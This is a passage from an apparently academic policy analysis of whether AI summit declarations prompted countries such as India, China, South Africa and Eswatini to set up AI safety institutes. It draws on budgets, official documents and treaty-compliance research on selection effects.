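India's ₹20.46 crore for safety is about $2.4 million, or less than $500,000 a year. The American institute had around twenty times that annual amount in 2024. India also allocated less to safety than Brazil plans to spend on its algorithmic transparency centre. The mission's budget for overheads is five times its safety budget. The safety budget also funds the thirteen research projects, which would average under $200,000 each even if they received all of it.

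The budget for the whole mission has also grown more slowly than the government planned. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut its spending estimate for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the following year. It had spent only ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25. As in Brazil, actual spending may be much lower than the planned headline figure.

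The institute may do more than its budget suggests because India has plenty of subsidised computing. The government's portal offers more than 38,000 processors for under ₹65 an hour, compared with a global price of over ₹200, so a cell could test a large open-weight model fairly cheaply. Computing is therefore less of a constraint for India than for African evaluators, though India would still need staff.

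### India is at stage 3

Official documents conflict on whether India has set up its institute. In March 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reported that the institute "has been launched", and then that it "will be set up" with its partners. The wording closely follows the January 2025 announcement. Officials may have reused the old paragraph, but they evidently did not update it to name a director, give a staff number or list the partners.

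The government treats the institute as a permanent part of its AI governance. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) list it under institutions, alongside a new AI Governance Group. In February 2026, another Press Information Bureau paper named both among the new bodies through which India would govern AI.

Twenty months after the minister's announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026). It warned that if India waited, other countries would define what AI safety means for the developing world.

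On balance, India just reaches stage 3. The government says it has established the institute the minister announced, and the institute's duties include benchmarks and measurement. A lower rating could be justified because those duties do not mention evaluating advanced models. Research grants to universities do not qualify India for stage 4 unless the universities have set up cells staffed by evaluators.

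Decoupling theory fits India better than it fits Nigeria or Rwanda. India's institute has a name, a broad mission and few visible results, roughly as Meyer and Rowan would predict. But its projects are real, and an institute with less than $500,000 a year would probably have few visible results even if everyone involved were sincere.

India also remains outside the network of safety institutes, even though it has an institute and Kenya, which has none, is a member. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) did not list India or China among the members in July 2026. It is unclear whether India applied. Its absence is odd because members have run joint tests in Hindi and Telugu and planned to continue their discussions at India's summit, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency.

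### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the hosts widened the agenda from frontier risks to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) reported that the declaration's endorsers included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

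The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras". One is the trustworthiness of AI systems. The others are skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes that all the principles are voluntary. Endorsing the declaration did not commit a government to building a testing body.

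Two documents that accompanied the declaration cover testing. One working group proposed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tools, benchmarks and standards. A small team in Kenya or Nigeria could save months of work by reusing a good benchmark from such a collection, if somebody maintained it.

The other document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, applies to companies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that leading AI developers agreed to publish anonymous data about how people use their systems and to test those systems more widely. The companies would do this testing themselves. It is meant to cover more languages, which could fix some of the failures that the network's testers found in Kiswahili and Telugu.

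### Did hosting matter more than signing?

Governments that hosted a summit are much more likely to have a safety institute than those that only signed a declaration. Britain, South Korea and France each hosted a summit and have an institute, and India has at least announced one. Most of the other Global South signatories at Bletchley have not announced one.

The timing also suggests a connection. Britain announced its institute the week before the Bletchley summit, and India announced its own less than two weeks before the Paris summit, which it co-chaired with France. India had also helped to negotiate the leaders' statement and sat on the steering group, so its officials were in regular contact with governments that already had institutes. Co-chairing the summit without one might have been embarrassing. Velasco and colleagues observed that the early summits benefited from hosts with expertise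 in advanced AI safety, and warned that later hosts might have less. Setting up an institute is a visible way for a host to address that concern.

However, hosts are unusual, because governments that offer to host a summit already have large ambitions in AI, and three of these four are rich. India had also started consulting on its institute by December 2024, over a year before the Delhi summit, so that summit can hardly have been the original cause, though co-chairing in Paris may have hurried the announcement. Rwanda is a partial counterexample. It hosted the Africa summit in Kigali, which was not part of the same series, and then created an AI agency with no known duty to evaluate advanced AI.

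Hosting also seems to have done little for the institute's budget. The government spent ₹65 crore on the Delhi summit, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That is more than three times what it had allocated to safety over five years. Hosting probably mattered more than signing in the decision to announce an institute, but neither led India to fund it properly.

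### China's association of existing institutions

China has no single government institute like Britain's. Its closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers and officials presented in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the summit. The association links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

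Unlike an institute, an association has members that keep their own staff, budgets and priorities. China's association can represent Chinese experts abroad and act as a contact for foreign institutes, but one of its members would have to carry out any model testing. India's cells are somewhat similar, but a ministry created India's institute and assigns tasks to the institute's partners.

China's interest in AI safety does not depend on the summits. It issued interim rules for generative AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, present those rules as part of an effort to establish labelling and safety assessments for AI-generated content. They also describe a national AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its second version, that includes guidelines on the risk of losing control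 of AI. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published the report, so it is more reliable on what China has issued than on how well officials carry out these measures.

Zeng works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which is not China's national institute despite its name. Similarly, the name "Kenya AISI" is not proof that Kenya has a national institute.

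China signed at Bletchley and in Paris but not the ministerial statement in Seoul. Its reasons are unclear. The Seoul statement is the only one of these texts that mentions institutes. It refers to "our AI safety institutes", and China did not have one at the time. Chinese officials may also have preferred to work through the United Nations, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want to place at the centre of global AI governance. Chinese organisations still formed their association nine months after the Seoul meeting. As in India, the Paris meeting was probably a stronger incentive than any text.

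China clearly has the ability to test advanced AI. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of advanced models covering risks such as cyberattacks and deception. If the government has formally given a laboratory like this the job of evaluating advanced AI, China is at stage 5, ahead of every other signatory considered so far. Without evidence of such a mandate, it is safer to leave China unrated.

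### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye had national AI bodies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, so signing the declaration there cannot explain why those bodies exist. Saudi Arabia founded its Data and AI Authority in 2019. The authority's AI Ethics Principles emphasise safe and reliable systems, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute builds the Falcon models. Türkiye's state research council had an AI institute by 2021.

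Some of them certainly employ people who could evaluate a model. The Technology Innovation Institute must test Falcon to improve it, and it signed the voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. But a developer that checks its own model does a different job from a public evaluator. It is not yet established whether any organization in the three countries evaluates advanced AI for the government, so all three should stay unrated, like Indonesia, Chile and the Philippines.

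India, China and the Gulf states had not joined the network by July 2026, although the Gulf states could easily have paid for an institute. They may have stayed out for reasons other than money, or the members may not have invited them.

### Why poverty is a weak explanation

India's budget is the best evidence that a lack of money alone does not explain the missing institutes. The government budgeted about $1.2 billion for AI and allocated $2.4 million of it to safety. Overheads received 1%, or about $12 million. Ministers evidently cared more about building a domestic AI industry, much as ministers in Rwanda and Nigeria did with far smaller budgets.

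India's example also makes poverty a less convincing excuse for other governments. Its safety programme costs less than $500,000 a year, and the ₦12 billion Nigeria has for research clusters would fund a programme of that size for well over a decade. A poor government could afford an institute as small as India's, though perhaps not one that regularly publishes tests of frontier models.

Capacity still affects what an institute can do after it opens. India has cheap processors, language researchers and companies that build large models, while Rwanda has few advanced specialists and high computing costs. With the same $500,000, an Indian team could probably test far more than a Rwandan one. Poverty can therefore reasonably explain why an institute is small or slow, but it does not adequately explain why a government has not assigned even two or three people to the work.

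## Would it have happened anyway? Signatories compared with non-signatories

India announced its safety institute about fifteen months after it signed the Bletchley Declaration. One would expect this order of events if signing led to the institute, but equally if India's officials already cared about AI, signed for that reason, and would have set up an institute anyway. Separating the two explanations requires estimating what India would have done without signing, which nobody can observe. Researchers who study treaties have argued about the same problem for thirty years.

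### The selection effect in research on treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments choose which treaties to make, and rarely bother to negotiate ones they expect to break. They were objecting to several scholars who, by the mid-1990s, had found that states usually keep to the treaties they sign, even when nobody punishes those that don't, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little.

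They compare this to a school board member checking whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen of its concerts and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a good compliance record may only mean that the treaties required very little.

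Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating this roughly by comparing the treaty's demands either with the situation when states signed or with a projection of the trend from the preceding years. The Bletchley Declaration is very shallow on either measure, since a signatory could honour it by carrying on as before.

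The best-studied example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for international transactions, for example by stopping importers from buying foreign currency. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions, after she controlled for other measurable differences between countries.

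von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If the two groups differ afterwards, the cause could be the drug or whatever made people choose it.

Von Stein's most telling evidence comes from the years before countries signed. About four years beforehand, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In that period, future signatories behaved much like countries that had already signed. This was partly because the IMF urged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. After correcting for hidden influences, such as a government's wish for good standing with the IMF, von Stein concluded that signing itself had little effect.

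Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select and constrain its members. Governments that don't intend to comply will mostly stay out, but those that join have staked their reputations and will try harder to comply when conditions get difficult. They also argued that early compliance can be an effect of the treaty, because a government that plans to sign has a reason to prepare.

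A later reanalysis, *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018), used a statistical method that allows for hidden influences but relies on fewer assumptions than von Stein's. It found both a selection effect and a real constraint, which was smaller but longer-lasting than Simmons had first reported.

Human rights treaties give less reason for optimism. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after she controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected.

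Hathaway does not claim to have proved that the treaties did harm. Governments with bad records may have been keener to ratify, or outsiders may have learned more about abuses in countries that did. But she suggests that ratification can relieve the pressure on a government to make difficult changes, because the government gets credit for its stated position and hardly anyone checks what it does. She found better results in full democracies, and thought activists might use the treaties to win gradual improvements over the long term.

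### What carries over to the summit declarations

The summit declarations needed no ratification, so a minister could endorse one without asking parliament. Simmons and Hopkins expect a treaty to be harder for a government to make than a policy announcement, because the government must find enough political support to bind itself. A signature at Bletchley is therefore weaker evidence of a government's intentions than a ratified treaty would be, and it probably constrains the government less afterwards.

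Bletchley had a strong selection effect because Britain chose whom to invite and only governments that attended could endorse the text. A country's absence from the list of signatories therefore doesn't mean its government refused to sign. If Britain preferred governments that were already active on AI, the signatories would have been ahead from the start. Kenya, at least, was already ahead of other African countries on safety.

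Hathaway's explanation partly fits the summits, because governments gained publicity from signing and nobody checked what they did next. But signing can only relieve pressure that already exists, and few people were demanding a safety institute from Nigeria's government in 2023. It therefore seems unlikely that signing made Nigeria do less than it otherwise would have.

Compliance before signing matters more here. Britain and India each announced an institute shortly before a summit they hosted or co-chaired, and may have wanted something to show the other delegates.

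### South Africa's withdrawn proposal

If signing at Bletchley led governments to build safety institutions, countries that did not sign should have made less progress. South Africa is a useful comparison with Nigeria because both have among the largest economies in Africa. South Africa did not sign at Bletchley or Seoul, but it signed in Paris.

In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, the new bodies it proposed included a National AI Safety Institute, a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson's office. South Africa, which had not signed at Bletchley, therefore proposed a safety institute three months before Kenya published its detailed plan for one.

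The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy on 26 April after his department confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources, as SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported. The government had gazetted the draft sixteen days earlier. In June the Cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

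It is unclear whether the institute will return. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in July, in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*, that the government would issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. That approach leaves less obvious room for a central laboratory. Van Rooyen (2026) also reported, in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, that the new draft should reach the Cabinet by March 2027 and then go out for public comment.

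South Africa was therefore at stage 2 for about two weeks, or at stage 1 if the draft gave the institute no task or place in government. It has had no active proposal since, and the withdrawn one was unfunded. The timetable in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) left the design of new institutions and the search for funding to the 2026/27 financial year.

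South Africa's proposal is hard to attribute to its signature, because the only summit text it had signed, in Paris, contains nothing on safety institutes. The idea probably came from institutes that other governments had already set up. If so, the summits may have influenced South Africa indirectly, by encouraging those governments.

### Eswatini's AI Safety and Standards Centre

Eswatini, a small kingdom bordering South Africa, has opened a centre with "AI Safety" in its name, which most of the Bletchley signatories have not done. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reported that the Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) and an organisation called AICE Africa launched it in Mbabane on 27 October 2026.

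ESWASA, the national standards body, provides leadership, standards expertise and coordination within the country. Its co-founder, AICE Africa, provides AI governance expertise, carries out the technical work and trains staff. The state therefore has a real role, but it depends on AICE Africa for much of the technical skill.

The centre does not test AI models yet. It will first modernise ESWASA's own operations, including a new AI platform for standards, certification and inspections. Training and services for industry will come later. The founders have also proposed a research and testing laboratory that would assess AI systems with African languages, data and social conditions in mind. They say certification must wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

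The centre plans to use two international standards, one for managing AI within an organisation and one for managing AI risks. Both mainly cover an organisation's procedures. A company with excellent procedures could still use a chatbot that gives dangerous answers in siSwati, so the laboratory would also need to test the models themselves.

Stage 2 is the closest match for Eswatini on the six-stage scale, because a public body has proposed a laboratory and described its task. The fit is imperfect. The centre exists, but its laboratory is only a proposal, and no reported law, Cabinet decision or ministerial order gives ESWASA the job of evaluating AI. A stricter reader could object that the plan appears in a launch announcement instead of a draft policy or bill, and does not mention advanced models.

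allAfrica's account does not link the centre to a summit declaration. ESWASA's director, Ncamiso Mhlanga, said standards bodies must be able to assess AI as businesses and public services adopt it. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, spoke of sovereignty and relying less on outsiders for evaluation. Kenyan officials gave much the same reasons for wanting their own institute.

### Egypt, Ghana, Malaysia and Vietnam

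There is too little evidence to rate the other four countries. Egypt and Ghana were among thirteen African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji. Ten of the thirteen had not signed at Bletchley, so African governments evidently did not need to sign to start planning for AI. However, a country can have a strategy without a testing body, as Nigeria does.

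DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a law firm's commentary, names Egypt among the few African countries that had adopted a national AI policy. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated safety institute anywhere in Africa in August 2025. Egypt and Ghana were therefore probably below stage 3 at that point, but either could have planned an institute or founded one since.

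Malaysia and Vietnam do not belong to the international network of institutes, but this is weak evidence about their plans because India is not a member either. It is not yet established whether Malaysia or Vietnam has proposed a body to evaluate advanced AI.

Neither these four countries nor Eswatini were on the official list of Paris signatories in February 2025. Egypt, Ghana and Eswatini belong to the African Union, whose Commission did sign, but its signature did not commit them to anything.

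### Signing compared with progress

The table below puts the countries side by side.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 or 2 | Stage 3 or above | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at Bletchley | Nigeria, Rwanda | Brazil, Kenya | India | Chile, China, Indonesia, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Did not sign at Bletchley | South Africa (after withdrawing its proposal) | Eswatini | None found | Egypt, Ghana, Malaysia, Vietnam |

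Three of the five rated signatories are above stage 0, compared with one of the two rated non-signatories. This small difference is almost no evidence that signing helped. If signing had no connection with progress, any two of these seven countries would be equally likely to be the non-signatories. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, at least three of the four countries above stage 0 would be signatories, so a result at least this favourable to signing would occur about 71% of the time.

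The comparison also depends heavily on one bad reference list from South Africa. If officials there had checked their sources, both rated non-signatories would now be above stage 0, and signing would seem to be a disadvantage.

The choice of countries creates a bias in the other direction. Eswatini is in the table because it made news by launching a centre. Well over a hundred developing countries did not sign at Bletchley, and most of them have probably done nothing similar. A random sample of non-signatories would almost certainly have done less than these two. But it would also include many small and poor countries that Britain had little reason to invite, so a gap between signatories and non-signatories could still be a selection effect.

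Comparing pairs of similar countries, such as Nigeria and South Africa, can also mislead. Braumoeller and colleagues explain why, using an American study of whether phone calls persuade people to vote. Two researchers took people who were on a list to receive a call but never got one, and matched them with similar people who were not on the list. Turnout in the two groups differed by 5.6%, although nobody in either group had received a call. The groups must have differed in some way that the data did not record. Countries are much harder to match than voters, and no dataset records a government's enthusiasm for AI.

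The table shows that signing was neither sufficient nor necessary for a government to plan a testing body. Nigeria and Rwanda signed and have no such plan, while South Africa and Eswatini each proposed a testing body without signing at Bletchley. Signing could still have had a modest effect in a country such as Kenya.

### Looking for the summits in the documents

With so few countries, documents are better evidence than counts. If a summit led to an institute, there should be traces of the summit in the text that founded or proposed the institute, the list of people who worked on it, the dates and the accounts.

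The Nigerian, Rwandan, Brazilian and Chinese measures came before Bletchley, so signing the declaration there cannot have caused them. The plans for the Kenyan and Indian institutes came later, but the timing alone doesn't show that signing prompted them, because most of the world's AI policy also came after Bletchley. India's national AI programme still had no institute four months after Bletchley, so preparing to co-chair the Paris summit is more likely to have prompted its plan than signing was.

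Official citations offer little evidence that signing the declarations led governments to build safety institutions. Nigeria, Kenya, India and Brazil have not presented any testing body as fulfilling what they signed. When South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies listed the international frameworks connected with its policy, it named those of the African Union, the OECD and UNESCO but no summit declaration. Officials could still have had a summit in mind without citing it, so the missing citations weaken the case that signing had an effect but do not disprove it.

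Sending ministers seems to have made little difference. The Nigerian and Rwandan ministers who went to Bletchley later oversaw AI policy at home, but neither country planned an institute. If Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, or his staff helped write the passages on the Kenyan institute, that would connect the network directly to the proposal.

The funding suggests that the declarations did not prompt the institutes, since they came with no money for them. India and Brazil planned to use their own money, and nobody has announced any for Kenya's institute. Eswatini's partners have not named a funder for the centre there, and knowing who pays for it would reveal much about who wanted it.

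### Other possible causes

Donor influence is the most serious rival explanation in Kenya. According to iAfrica, an adviser at the British High Commission said his government's role was to finance the policy process and offer expertise where needed. A ministry that drafts a policy with British money may well propose a British kind of institution, whether or not its minister signed a declaration in 2023. But donor support is not enough by itself, since Rwanda had German help with its AI policy and that policy proposed no safety institute.

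The African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024 could have influenced every African country in the comparison, since it applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. DLA Piper described South Africa's draft as in line with the strategy's call to member states, and Kenya's drafters reviewed the strategy. It might explain why Kenya, South Africa and Eswatini all made plans after mid-2024, but it can't explain why Nigeria did not. It also doesn't apply to India or Brazil. Okolo and Raji call the strategy non-binding guidance, a weakness it shares with the summit declarations.

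UNESCO's influence is harder to trace. Its member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and it helps governments assess how ready their laws, institutions and skills are for AI. An assessment could show that a country has nobody able to check AI systems, and officials could then propose a body to do it. It is unclear whether this happened in any of these countries. South Africa's drafters did plan ethical standards based on UNESCO's and the OECD's, but those would more naturally lead to an ethics board than to a testing laboratory.

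The EU AI Act, a law that sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, has more visible effects. Okolo and Raji discuss the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread to other parts of the world. Brazil's bill also sorts systems by risk, and South Africa's drafters cited the EU law as part of an international trend towards this kind of regulation. The Act is a good explanation for proposed regulators and audits, but a poorer one for safety institutes, which can test a model without having any rule to enforce.

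AI models have also become far more capable since 2023, and many more people, companies and ministries use them. Officials could notice this without a summit. Mhlanga's reason for the Eswatini centre was that AI is becoming part of everyday business and public services. Growing capabilities can explain why so many governments made plans between 2024 and 2026, but they are less useful for explaining why Kenya proposed an institute and Rwanda did not, because every government saw the same progress.

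### Could the summits have worked through these other causes?

Supporters of the process view can reasonably reply that a rival cause on this list may itself be partly a result of the summits. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and was also a donor in Kenya. If Bletchley led Britain to spend more on AI policy in Kenya, and that money led to the proposed institute, then subtracting the effect of British money before judging the summit would also subtract part of the summit's own effect.

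The same reply applies to the comparison between countries. If South African officials copied the idea of an institute from governments that had met at the summits, then the summits indirectly influenced South Africa too. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would then make the summits look less effective than they were.

This argument supports the claim that the summits had an effect much better than the claim that signing did. If an idea can reach South Africa, which didn't sign the Bletchley Declaration, it could presumably have reached Kenya even if Kenya hadn't signed.

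The reply also needs evidence, because without it, supporters could credit the summits with almost anything that happened after 2023. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation that November, so neither started at Bletchley. British aid is easier to connect with the summit. The case for an indirect effect would be much stronger if the High Commission's records showed that its support for Kenyan AI policy began or grew after November 2023, and that officials cited Bletchley to justify the spending. If Britain had already planned the same support as part of its wider digital work in Kenya, the summit would deserve little credit.
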